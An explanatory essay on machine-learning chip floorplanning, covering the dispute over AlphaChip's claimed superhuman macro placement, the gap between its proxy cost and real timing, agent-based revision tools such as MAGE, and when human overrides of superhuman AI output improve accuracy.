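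Engineers can't measure timing accurately when only the macros are in place, because software still has to place the standard cells, build the network that distributes the clock signal, route every wire and make final adjustments. A connection that looks short on the floorplan may end up as a long wire. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports that engineers repeat this cycle for months and wait up to 72 hours for each evaluation.

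### Placing one macro at a time

Mirhoseini and colleagues' system, which Google named AlphaChip in 2024, treats floorplanning as a game in which each move places one macro. Placing 1,000 clusters of components on 1,000 squares allows more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ arrangements, compared with the paper's figure of 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
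2. A graph network reads the netlist and describes each component in numbers.
3. A policy network takes the macros in order of size, largest first, and gives every square a probability for the current macro. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.
4. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and pushes overlapping components apart.
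5. Software scores the layout, and training adjusts the networks so that high-scoring choices become more likely.

The graph network starts with a list of numbers $v_i$ for each component, based on its type, size, position and connections. It then repeats two updates:

$$e_{ij}=f(v_i,v_j,w_{ij}),\qquad v_i=\operatorname{mean}_j\,e_{ij}$$

The first combines the descriptions of two connected components with a learned weight $w_{ij}$, and the second averages these results over all of a component's connections. After a few rounds, a memory's description also reflects the logic it connects to, and what that logic connects to in turn. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 finished floorplans before using it to place macros.

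AlphaChip also pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), before placing new ones. It then trained on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 graphics processors (GPUs). It can skip this last stage and produce a layout in under a second, though usually a worse one.

### A lower cost with worse timing

Training needs tens of thousands of scored layouts, so Mirhoseini and colleagues replaced the full evaluation with a proxy cost:

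$$\text{proxy cost}=W+\lambda C+\gamma D$$

The reward is this number with a minus sign in front, and AlphaChip receives it only after the whole layout is complete.

$W$ is the estimated wirelength. For each connection, the software draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its end points and adds the rectangle's width and height. If the end points are at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 1), the estimate is 6 + 4 = 10. The software adds up these estimates for the whole block and scales the total. $C$ is congestion, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid, and $D$ measures how densely the components are packed. The *Nature* paper sets both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0.01, but later tests of Google's public code used 0.5 for both, partly on the advice of Google engineers.

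Here are two invented layouts of the same block, with weights of 0.5 and a clock interval of 1,000 picoseconds:

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Congestion | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Proxy cost | 0.850 | 0.980 |
| Delays on the three slowest paths (ps) | 700, 850, 1,150 | 900, 950, 990 |
| Worst negative slack (ps) | −150 | None |

Layout A's cost is 0.050 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.850. It is lower than B's on every term, and with weights of 0.01 A's total would still be lower, at 0.066 against 0.0735. A's three paths are also faster on average. But A puts one memory far from the logic that needs its data soonest, and that wire has the same weight in the formula as any other. Unless engineers can fix the path later, the chip has to run about 13% slower, whereas every path in layout B meets the timing limit.

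### Google's case for "superhuman"

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) called their layouts "superhuman or comparable" in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their *Nature* paper a year later described the layouts as "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers in all key metrics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* described the layouts in three generations of TPU as superhuman, without adding "or comparable".

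In *Nature*, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with the engineers' production layouts for five TPU blocks. Counting the wins in their table gives a mixed picture:

| Measure | AlphaChip better | Engineers better |
|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | 5 blocks | 0 |
| Total negative slack | 2 | 3 |
| Area | 4 | 1 |
| Power | 3 | 2 |
| Wirelength | 3 | 2 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 | 4 |

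All the congestion figures were acceptably low. Total negative slack is less clearly comparable, because in one block it was 170 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 98 for the engineers. The figures also come from before detailed routing.

The saving in time is more striking than the difference in quality. In a conference talk, Goldie and Mirhoseini showed one TPU block that took engineers six to eight weeks to lay out and had 57.07 metres of wire. AlphaChip's version took 24 hours and had 55.42 metres, 2.9% less. The *Nature* paper gives the same two lengths but a time of six hours for AlphaChip.

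Google's other evidence is that its chip designers use the layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, 15 into the v5p and 25 into Trillium, the sixth generation. Seven more went into Axion, Google's general-purpose processor, and the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind published a chart of the average reduction in wirelength, but neither source gives the layouts' timing or power.

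Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. It produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts, but Goldie and colleagues give no score for that comparison.

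Engineers' willingness to use a layout in an expensive product is good evidence that the layout works. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even when AlphaChip's layouts measured better. But adoption doesn't show that the learned policy was the best way to produce the layout. In early production use, the team improved AlphaChip's layouts with simulated annealing, the older method that AlphaChip's critics prefer.

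### An old algorithm on public designs

Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s. The program starts with any complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ falls during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, the program accepts an increase of 0.001 about 82% of the time. At 0.0001, it does so about once in 22,000 tries. The early tolerance lets it escape from layouts that no single change can improve.

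Mirhoseini and colleagues tested annealing on their five blocks and found that it gave 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip, despite running for 18 hours. Another group at Google thought this version of annealing was too weak. In its 2022 paper, "Stronger Baselines", annealing with extra kinds of moves and better starting layouts beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the paper's experiments didn't support its conclusions.

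Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, then tested Google's public code on public designs and found that annealing and human experts generally did better. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined the two critical studies and concluded that AlphaChip performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also argued that better timing can't be attributed to a method whose objective function ignores timing.

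Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own work. They point out that Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither. Andrew Kahng helped to create RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip beat in *Nature*. Markov also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* announced an investigation of the AlphaChip paper in September 2023 and, according to Goldie and colleagues, completed it in April 2024. The journal didn't retract the paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum by Goldie, Mirhoseini and their co-authors.

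Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since rewritten their study as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, and the current version is up to date as of November 2025. They used three public processor designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros, each in three manufacturing technologies. Experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California, San Diego, where Cheng and Kahng work, supplied layouts that took under 12 hours each. Commercial software then completed every layout, including all the wiring, so the results measure power, performance and area (PPA) at a later stage than those in *Nature*.

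The results for BlackParrot, the design with 220 macros, in the oldest technology were as follows:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,013 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 | 2.6 |
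| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 | Not applicable |

The CPU-hours count each GPU as ten ordinary processors, as the *Nature* paper did. Annealing has the lowest proxy cost and the worst total timing, while the human layout has the highest proxy cost and the best timing, so the invented example above is plausible. In all nine tests, AlphaChip had a better proxy cost than the experts, but the experts had less total negative slack.

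Annealing's advantage over AlphaChip is narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. Annealing had a lower proxy cost in six of the nine tests and used less wire in seven, with far less computing power. But AlphaChip had less total negative slack in six tests according to the paper's text, or five according to its table.

These timing results are also noisy. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch three times on one design with the same random seed, the total negative slack was −164, −228 and −355 nanoseconds. Over repeated runs on that design, annealing averaged −94 and AlphaChip −160. That comparison favours annealing, but it omitted AlphaChip's pre-training, which its creators consider essential.

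Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy cost predicts the final results, using 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design. Its rank correlation was 0.40 with wirelength but only 0.05 with worst negative slack. Of two layouts picked at random from this sample, the one with the lower proxy cost has less wire about 70% of the time and better worst-path timing about 53% of the time. The proxy cost is therefore almost no help with timing when an engineer is choosing among good layouts, though the correlation would probably be higher if the sample included bad ones.

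### Answered and unanswered objections

Goldie and colleagues had objected that the 2023 tests crippled AlphaChip. The update deals with much of this:

| Objection to the 2023 tests | Updated assessment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Uses the model that Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks | The model had not practised on similar designs |
| 26 programs collecting practice data instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | 256 collecting programs, 8 GPUs and longer runs | Half the GPUs |
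| Training stopped too early | Twice the suggested number of training rounds, and new attempts after failures | Some runs still failed |
| Outdated 45 and 12 nanometre technologies | Adds 7 nanometre designs | Those with timing results use an academic version of the technology |
| Missing input files | Public designs, files and scripts | The 12 nanometre technology is proprietary |

The smaller number of GPUs probably matters little, because Google's researchers had recommended using eight. The effect of pre-training is less clear. Google's researchers recommend additional pre-training on blocks similar to the user's own, as The Decoder reports in *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip letting researchers train AI on custom chip*. Cheng and colleagues tried this with altered versions of their smallest design and got a worse result than with Google's released model. With the 324-macro design,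 pre-training failed when they included more variants.

They also found that pre-training saved little time on the smallest design, although Google had reported a large saving. Pre-training did help on a 532-macro design made from four copies of a public Google example, where training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model succeeded. Annealing still got a slightly lower proxy cost than the pre-trained model, 0.693 against 0.707, and took 10 hours instead of 189. They could not test that design's timing with the available files.

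Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the standard cells because it works better than the spring-based method. Cheng and colleagues left it out of the update to test the method in the *Nature* paper, a choice that still favours the critics. Their results are therefore a fair test of the 2021 claim, but not of the best layouts Google can produce today.

Google has also answered some objections. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip benefited from a rough initial placement made by commercial software, which Markov called an undisclosed advantage. Goldie and colleagues removed that step for a TPU block and found no loss of quality, and it also had little effect on the test design in the updated assessment. Google has released the learning code, instructions for pre-training and a trained model, although two of the older components are available only as programs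 without source code.

Goldie and colleagues also called the comparison with commercial software unfair because the software came out years after AlphaChip and might have built on it. In response, Cheng and colleagues tested versions of the software from 2019 onwards on one design and got similar results. In eight of the nine main tests, its layouts used the least wire, and it took at most about two hours.

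The main gap in Google's case is data on the TPU blocks, which are secret, so no outsider can run a strong version of annealing on them or check the human layouts. When Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results, they provided none. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone outside Google.

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, with MediaTek as a design partner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The block counts from Goldie and colleagues end two generations earlier, with Trillium. A newer chip's performance is weak evidence of how good its floorplan is, because so much else changes between generations.

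AlphaChip may well have beaten Google's engineers on many TPU blocks, especially when the engineers had limited time, and still lose to experts on public designs, since the blocks, tools and people were all different. But "superhuman" usually implies that experts can't match the system, and on public designs they matched it in less than a day. The claim that AlphaChip is superhuman therefore rests on Google's private comparisons, and is much weaker than the same claim about chess or Go programs, which anyone can test.

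### What the reward leaves unexplained

Suppose an engineer asks why a memory is in the top left corner of a layout. Software can give a contrastive answer by moving the memory to another square and recomputing the proxy cost. If the move adds 0.004 to the wirelength and 0.02 to the congestion, the cost rises by 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.014. This answer is exact, and it shows that the corner is better than the other square by the measure AlphaChip learned to optimise.

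It doesn't show why the policy chose the corner. The reward is a single number for the complete layout, so it doesn't separate one macro's contribution from those of the hundreds around it. A position may also make sense only because of where later macros went. And since identical training runs can produce different layouts, some positions are probably arbitrary, like AlphaZero's preference for one of two equally good opening moves.

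Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed that AlphaChip tends to arrange macros in a ring around the standard cells, which shortens the wires. It also puts macros on the same datapath (the route that data takes through the circuit) close together, which helps timing. The researchers suggest that the graph network gives such macros similar descriptions, because it averages over neighbours, and that the policy then makes similar choices for them. This is plausible, but it is only a hypothesis. It could be tested by changing the description of a single macro inside the network, much as researchers wrote new plans into the Sokoban network, and checking whether AlphaChip then places that macro somewhere else.

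Even if confirmed, an account of this kind would explain only how AlphaChip lowers its proxy cost. If a signal from the memory in the corner arrives 150 picoseconds late, an engineer has a good reason to move the memory, even though doing so raises the proxy cost.

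## How engineers revise machine-made floorplans

A late signal is only one reason to move a memory. Engineers at chip companies usually revise a commercial tool's macro placement by hand before the design goes any further, and Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik (2026), in *MAGE*, put the time this takes at days to weeks. They built a program to do part of that work. (Kahng also co-wrote the tests in which experts had better timing than AlphaChip.)

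### What engineers change

| What they look at | Typical change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Put memories that belong to the same unit together | The logic that uses them can sit together too |
| Data flow | Arrange groups in the order that data passes through them | Signals have less distance to cover |
| Alignment | Stack macros of equal width or height | Wires get straight channels |
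| Pin access | Turn a macro so that its pins (connection points) face open space | Wires can't easily reach pins that press against a neighbour |
| Power grid | Keep the stacks regular | The metal lines that supply power are easier to lay out |
| Empty space | Push macros towards the edges | Standard cells need one large connected area |

The last change matters because placers that minimise wirelength often leave macros in the middle of the block. In *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that these macros split the free area into separate pieces. Connected standard cells can then end up in different pieces, which lengthens the wires and delays the signals.

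Software can easily miss problems with pin access. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that flipping a macro may hardly change the estimated wirelength, yet it can decide whether wires can reach the pins. According to the paper, engineers first look at a picture of the layout and fix visible faults, such as a narrow channel, because this takes almost no effort. Then they place the standard cells to get an early estimate of timing and congestion, and run full routing only on the best candidates.

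### One move that delays a hundred signals

Suppose a block has memories stacked along its left and right edges and a clock interval of 1,000 picoseconds. Memory M is in the top left corner, but the logic that reads it is on the right, so its signal takes 1,150 picoseconds. Each 100 micrometres of wire adds 40 picoseconds. An engineer moves M 600 micrometres to the right, next to the right-hand stack, and its signal now takes 910 picoseconds.

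But M now sticks out into a channel that 300 other wires use, which cuts the channel's capacity from 400 wires to 200. The remaining 100 wires must take a detour of 250 micrometres, which delays each signal by 100 picoseconds. These signals had 60 picoseconds to spare, so they now arrive 40 picoseconds late.

| Layout | M's signal (ps) | Room in the channel | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ps) |
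|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,150 | 400 wires | −150 | −150 |
| M moved next to the right-hand stack | 910 | 200 wires | −40 | −4,000 |
| M swapped with R | 910 | 400 wires | None | 0 |

The swap in the last row uses R, a memory of the same size in the right-hand stack. It uses up 240 of the 300 picoseconds that R's slowest signal had to spare, so the signal still arrives on time, and the channel stays open. Nobody could find this swap from the picture alone, because the picture doesn't show that R's signals have time to spare.

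Li and colleagues' program, which is also called PlaceReasoner-Beta, made a similar trade when it revised an elongated floorplan for a display controller. The worst negative slack improved by 3.9%, but the total negative slack got 49.5% worse. The program kept the revision because it ranks layouts by their worst path first.

A pattern that works in one floorplan can fail in another. For an elongated version of a processor, the program moved the macros into the four corners, an arrangement taken from a related design, and total negative slack fell from 6.81 nanoseconds to 0.15. For the square version, the same arrangement was worse than the starting layout.

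### MAGE's six rules and four scores

Kahng and colleagues' program, MAGE, follows six rules. Expert engineers commonly use them but seldom write them down:

- Place macros along the edges of the block where possible.
- Stack macros that have matching widths or heights.
- Turn each macro so that its pins face open space or nearby logic.
- Keep macros away from the block's inputs and outputs.
- Avoid pockets, which are gaps too small or narrow to hold standard cells.
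- Keep the remaining space compact and in one piece.

They also defined four measures of "human-likeness", each running from 0 to 1. The whitespace score measures how close the free regions are to rectangles, and the pocket score is the share of free space outside pockets. The alignment score combines contact with the block's edges, aligned macro edges, filled corners and correct stacking. The notch score measures how smooth the outline of the macros is:

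$$S_{\text{notch}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\sum_i d_i\,\ell_i}{2\,c_w L}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the depth of notch $i$, $\ell_i$ is its length, $L$ is the length of the whole outline, and $c_w$ is the minimum width of a channel between macros. A step in the outline counts as a notch only if it is deeper than $c_w$.

For example, a floorplan might have an outline of 4,000 micrometres, a minimum channel of 20 micrometres, and two notches. One notch is 30 micrometres deep and 200 long, and the other is 100 deep and 400 long. Their areas add up to 6,000 + 40,000 = 46,000 square micrometres. Dividing this by 2 × 20 × 4,000 gives 0.29, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.71. If an engineer lines up the macros at the second notch to remove it, the score rises to 0.96.

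The overall score is the average of the four scores. None of them depends on which macros are connected to each other, so they leave out hierarchy and data flow. Swapping M and R in the example above fixes the timing but would not change any of the four scores.

### How MAGE revises a layout

MAGE starts from a layout that a commercial tool has produced. Several agents then work on it, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, a vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text):

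1. One agent reads the list of connections and looks up stored notes on the design.
2. Another groups the macros by their names, which reflect the design's hierarchy, and counts the connections between groups.
3. A third gives each group a region, draws lines between connected groups, inspects the picture and revises the regions up to five times.
4. A checker tests whether each group fits in its region.
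5. Further agents arrange the macros of one group, then copy, mirror or rotate that arrangement for groups of the same kind.
6. An auditor that has not seen the earlier reasoning examines the pictures and test results, and sends faults back to step 3 or step 5.

In BlackParrot, a public processor design, the auditor found 158 violations of the rule about inputs and outputs. It proposed moving every macro in the bottom half up by at least 10 micrometres, which an engineer could check in minutes. The move would fix all the violations without changing the macros' relative positions.

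MAGE can also run a tournament. It makes six versions of the layout, estimates the routed wirelength of each and keeps the best three. The next round starts with three copies of the best version, two of the second and one of the third, along with notes on which earlier suggestions helped. Six rounds take about ten hours and cost $310 on average. The tournament ranks versions by wirelength alone, so the rules and the audits have to keep the layout tidy.

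### Results against an expert and a commercial tool

Kahng and colleagues compared MAGE with human expert layouts of three designs, after full routing:

| Design | Macros | Worst negative slack, expert / MAGE (ps) | Total negative slack, expert / MAGE (ns) | Wire, expert / MAGE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | −88 / −81 | −46.8 / −32.7 | 4.68 / 4.42 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | −97 / −88 | −321.9 / −139.7 | 25.9 / 27.0 |
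| MemPool | 324 | −49 / −32 | −11.9 / −0.8 | 107.6 / 107.3 |

On average, MAGE reduced worst negative slack by 18.3% and total negative slack by 72.5%, with about the same power. Without MemPool, which had little total negative slack to begin with, the average reduction in total negative slack is about 45%.

The expert's figures for BlackParrot match those in the updated tests of AlphaChip, in which experts spent less than 12 hours on each layout. MAGE therefore seems to have beaten a layout that an expert made fairly quickly, which is less impressive than beating one that engineers had refined for weeks.

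The commercial comparison covers two releases of one unnamed tool in nine tests on seven designs. MAGE had 70% less total negative slack than one release and 74% less than the other, and its worst negative slack was 19% and 11% smaller, respectively. But it used almost 30% more wire and about 4% more power, which a designer of a battery-powered device might not accept. On MemPool, MAGE's worst negative slack was larger than that of either commercial layout.

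Much of MAGE's advantage comes from the notes it looks up in the first step. These include records of earlier runs and accepted arrangements, grouped by the design they belong to. Kahng and colleagues removed the notes in one test and the visual checks in another. In a third, they replaced the meaningful names in the design with generic ones, which also made the notes impossible to look up.

| Version | Ariane, total negative slack (ns) | BlackParrot, total negative slack (ns) |
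|---|---|---|
| Full MAGE | −32.7 | −139.7 |
| No notes | −60.2 | −258.0 |
| No notes and generic names | −69.9 | −310.8 |
| No visual checks | −109.0 | −221.9 |
| Human expert | −46.8 | −321.9 |

Without the notes, MAGE does worse than the expert on Ariane and keeps only part of its lead on BlackParrot. The notes therefore make the comparison a poor guide to how MAGE would do against an expert on a new design. They don't make it unfair, because experts also reuse what they learned from earlier work. Kahng and colleagues held back two designs until MAGE was finished, but these had no expert layouts. MAGE's layouts for them had 40% and 27% less total negative slack than the commercial tool's.

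### Whether tidy layouts make better chips

Kahng and colleagues believe that human-like order improves the timing, and they traced the late signals in two designs to find out how. In Ariane, most of the gain came from the clock signal reaching different parts of the chip at more similar times than in the commercial layout. In BlackParrot, MAGE left more room around the critical logic, and 6,868 paths were late instead of 9,622. Both explanations are plausible, but a tidy layout differs from an untidy one in many ways at once, so comparing two layouts doesn't establish which difference improved the timing.

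Layouts with higher human-likeness scores tended to have better timing. The correlation was 0.38, so the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in timing. This may overstate the effect of human-likeness, because MAGE's layouts scored high on both measures and MAGE has other advantages, such as its notes.

When Kahng and colleagues removed the notes, total negative slack grew by 84% on average, while the human-likeness score barely changed. Layouts with similar human-likeness scores can therefore differ greatly in timing. Human-like order may still matter, though. One note recommended arranging BlackParrot symmetrically in four quarters, a pattern that an expert would recognise but that the four scores do not measure.

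The scores also seem to measure a floorplan's tidiness rather than its resemblance to human work, because MAGE scored 6% higher than the human expert. Kahng and colleagues explain that experts accept a slightly jagged outline in return for other benefits, such as easier access to pins.

Xue and colleagues come closer to separating the possible causes. They trained a policy to adjust an existing layout one macro at a time, rewarding it for shortening wires and for moving macros towards the edges. Without the edge reward, the policy still produced shorter estimated wirelength than a similar policy that placed macros from scratch. Adding the edge reward to the from-scratch policy also helped. Revising a complete layout and keeping macros near the edges therefore each seem to help on their own.

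None of these studies measured whether tidy layouts are easier to understand. Kahng and colleagues list easier interpretation among the benefits of regular layouts, but no engineers judged MAGE's layouts. A direct test would give engineers a tidy and an untidy layout with equally good timing and measure how long they take to find the cause of a late signal or to make room for one more memory.

### Fixed rules and expert examples

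Rules can also limit what a placer may do while it is working. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Reinforcement Learning–based Rectilinear Macro Placement Under Human Constraints*, added this to Google's public code. The first macro of each group may go only near the edge of the block, and later ones must line up with macros of the same group. The reward also includes a penalty for spreading a group out:

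$$C_H=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} d_{ij}}{\sum_{i\ne j}\min(w_{ij},h_{ij})}$$

$G$ is the number of groups, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of macros $i$ and $j$ in group $g$, and $w_{ij}$ and $h_{ij}$ are their combined width and height. Two macros that are each 10 micrometres wide and 20 tall have a combined width of 20 and a combined height of 40. When they are side by side, their centres are 10 apart and the penalty is 10 / 20, or 0.5. When their centres are 60 apart, the penalty is 3.

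After the policy has placed everything, a final program shifts, swaps and flips macros, and undoes any change that blocks a pin. Le and colleagues tested the method on three industrial chips that designers had spent weeks working on using a commercial tool. The method took 14 to 28 hours per chip, and its floorplans had less total negative slack than the designers' on all three, though the difference on one was negligible. Its floorplans also had more violations of manufacturing rules on all three chips, including one where they had 23,542 and the designers' had 6,619. Engineers would have to fix these violations, so the method saves less time than it appears to.

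Some of what experts know is hard to write down as rules. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this knowledge from expert-assisted layouts of two designs, with 50 layouts for each. They split each finished layout into a sequence of single placements and trained a reward model to prefer the expert's position for each macro. One version compared the expert's position with a random legal one, and the other learned from the whole sequence.

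On the training designs, the first version picked out the expert's position at least 99% of the time. That is easier than it sounds, since most random positions are probably bad. By most measures, the expert's layouts were still better than those of the policies trained on these rewards. On a very different design, the first version's accuracy fell to 9%, the same as an untrained model's, while the second version's was 38%.

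Yet the policy trained with the first version had much better worst negative slack on that design (−22 nanoseconds against −48) and slightly better total negative slack, so agreement with experts was a poor guide to timing in this case. Engineers also can't read a learned reward. They can edit one of MAGE's rules if they disagree with it, but they can't find the rule behind a preference that the model learned from examples.

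### Suggestions from vision-language models

Engineers often position the largest blocks by hand, restrict others to certain regions and leave the rest to software, according to *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"* (John, 2026). In VeoPlace, a system from Harvard and Google DeepMind, a vision-language model suggests the regions. The system shows the model earlier layouts with their wirelengths and requests a rectangle for each of up to 256 macros (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *See it to Place it*). An existing placer then works inside these rectangles, or the software adds a penalty that pulls each macro towards its rectangle. The system adds the results to the examples it shows the model in the next request.

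The suggestions shortened the estimated wire length in nine of ten designs with a learned placer, by up to 32%, and lengthened it by 12% in the tenth. With DREAMPlace, a stronger placer, they shortened it in all eight designs, but by only 0.5% to 4.4%.

The model contributes something, because its suggestions gave better results than random regions, even when the random regions had twice as many attempts. Uchendu told John that the models help "just from using actual spatial reasoning". But when Uchendu and colleagues removed the pictures or attached them to the wrong layouts, the results changed by less than 0.8%, so the written coordinates may give the model enough information. Differences this small make it hard to be sure, because VeoPlace's whole benefit was no more than 0.8% on three of the eight designs.

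Pictures mattered more in PlaceReasoner-Beta, where the model chooses the exact position and orientation of every macro. It proposes five layouts, and software checks them for overlaps, blocked pins and other faults. Other agents examine the results after standard-cell placement and again after routing, and request specific changes. Li and colleagues tested eight designs on both a square and an elongated floorplan. All 16 layouts from the full system could be routed, but without pictures, three of the elongated ones could not. On the square floorplans, the version without pictures sometimes had better timing than the full system.

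Removing the written placement advice did even more damage in the hardest case, an elongated processor whose total negative slack went from 0.08 to 2,650 nanoseconds. The advice included keeping macros near the edges and grouping related macros, so this is some of the best evidence that engineers' usual rules improve the chip itself, at least where space is tight.

Revising after routing helped in 11 of the 16 tasks. In some of the others, the slowest signals ran entirely between standard cells, so moving macros could affect them only indirectly. Among layouts that met the manufacturing rules, the full system's had the best timing on all eight square floorplans, but Li and colleagues compared it only with four older automatic placers, not with engineers.

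### Trusting an unfamiliar layout

Good measurements don't always persuade engineers to use a layout, as AlphaChip's creators found at Google. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Meta and university researchers, reports that designers sometimes can't explain why an AI-generated solution works, and that this undermines trust in it. The paper is about chip design in general, not floorplans specifically. It describes the problem as more serious than in software because a company can patch a faulty program, while a fault in a finished chip is extremely expensive to correct.

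They also warn that many of the reasons behind design decisions exist only in engineers' heads and are lost when those engineers leave. An engineer who finds a memory in an odd place may not know whether a colleague put it there for a good reason, the software found a real advantage, or the position is arbitrary. The layout looks the same in all three cases, but moving the memory is safe only if its position is arbitrary.

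A familiar pattern is weak evidence of a layout's quality, though it makes the layout easier to accept. MAGE's layouts were just as tidy without its notes as with them, but their timing was much worse, so an engineer judging by appearance would have accepted both versions. The same engineer could also have rejected the commercial layouts of MemPool, which were less tidy than MAGE's but had better worst negative slack.

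MAGE's audit reports and PlaceReasoner-Beta's requests for changes could help here, because they give a reason for each change that an engineer can check. But none of these placement studies gave engineers an explanation of a layout and measured whether it helped them. A useful experiment would have two groups of engineers revise the same machine-made layout, one with the audit report and one without, and then route the original and every revision. Including the original would show whether either group's changes improved the chip.

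## When human changes improve or worsen superhuman output

An engineer who moves a memory block in a machine-made floorplan can improve the chip if they know something that the software's score leaves out, such as a signal that arrives late. To improve on any superhuman system's output, a person must know something that the system doesn't and recognise when that knowledge applies.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure. It is usually accurate but can go wrong in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. They don't have to be better than the camera in general to do this, because snow is easy to recognise. A superhuman system's errors are rare and seldom have such an obvious sign.

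### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with one right answer, and gets 950 of them right. A person who replaces any of those 950 answers with a different one creates an error. Changing one of the other 50 helps only if the person's own answer is right, and people can notice a mistake without knowing how to fix it.

Let $R$ be the number of right outputs that the person overrules, $W$ the number of wrong ones, and $q$ the chance that the person's replacement for a wrong output is right. The joint accuracy is then

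$$\frac{950-R+qW}{1000}$$

The overrides help only if $qW$ is greater than $R$. If $p$ is the share of overrides that hit a real error, this condition becomes

$$p>\frac{1}{1+q}$$

If a person's replacements for wrong outputs are right 60% of the time, more than 62.5% of their overrides must replace a wrong output for accuracy to improve. Only 5% of random overrides would replace a wrong output.

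| Overrides | Right outputs overruled | Wrong outputs overruled | Errors fixed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 100 at random | 95 | 5 | 3 | 85.8% |
| 100 that look suspicious | 75 | 25 | 15 | 89.0% |
| 20 clear cases | 5 | 15 | 9 | 95.4% |
| Every error and nothing else | 0 | 50 | 30 | 98.0% |

The person who overrules 100 suspicious outputs finds half of the system's errors, five times as many as they would by chance, but still lowers the joint accuracy by six percentage points.

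A person's judgement can go from useful to harmful simply because the system improves. Suppose someone overrules half of a system's wrong outputs and 1% of its right ones, and 60% of their replacements for the wrong outputs are correct. If the system is 95% accurate, they raise the joint accuracy to about 95.6%. If the system is 99% accurate, they lower it to about 98.3%, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

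Many chess positions have several good moves, so overriding the engine may barely lower the chance of winning. A fair calculation would therefore use the change in winning chances instead of counting right and wrong answers. But a superhuman engine's move is seldom much worse than a person's alternative, so the person usually has little to gain by overriding it.

Fok and Weld judge a person's reliance on a system by what the person could have expected, an approach they call strategy-graded reliance. If the person is right 60% of the time and the system 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should accept the system's answer, even if it later turns out to be wrong. However, always deferring to the stronger party can't produce complementarity, which requires information about the particular case.

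### What happened in experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

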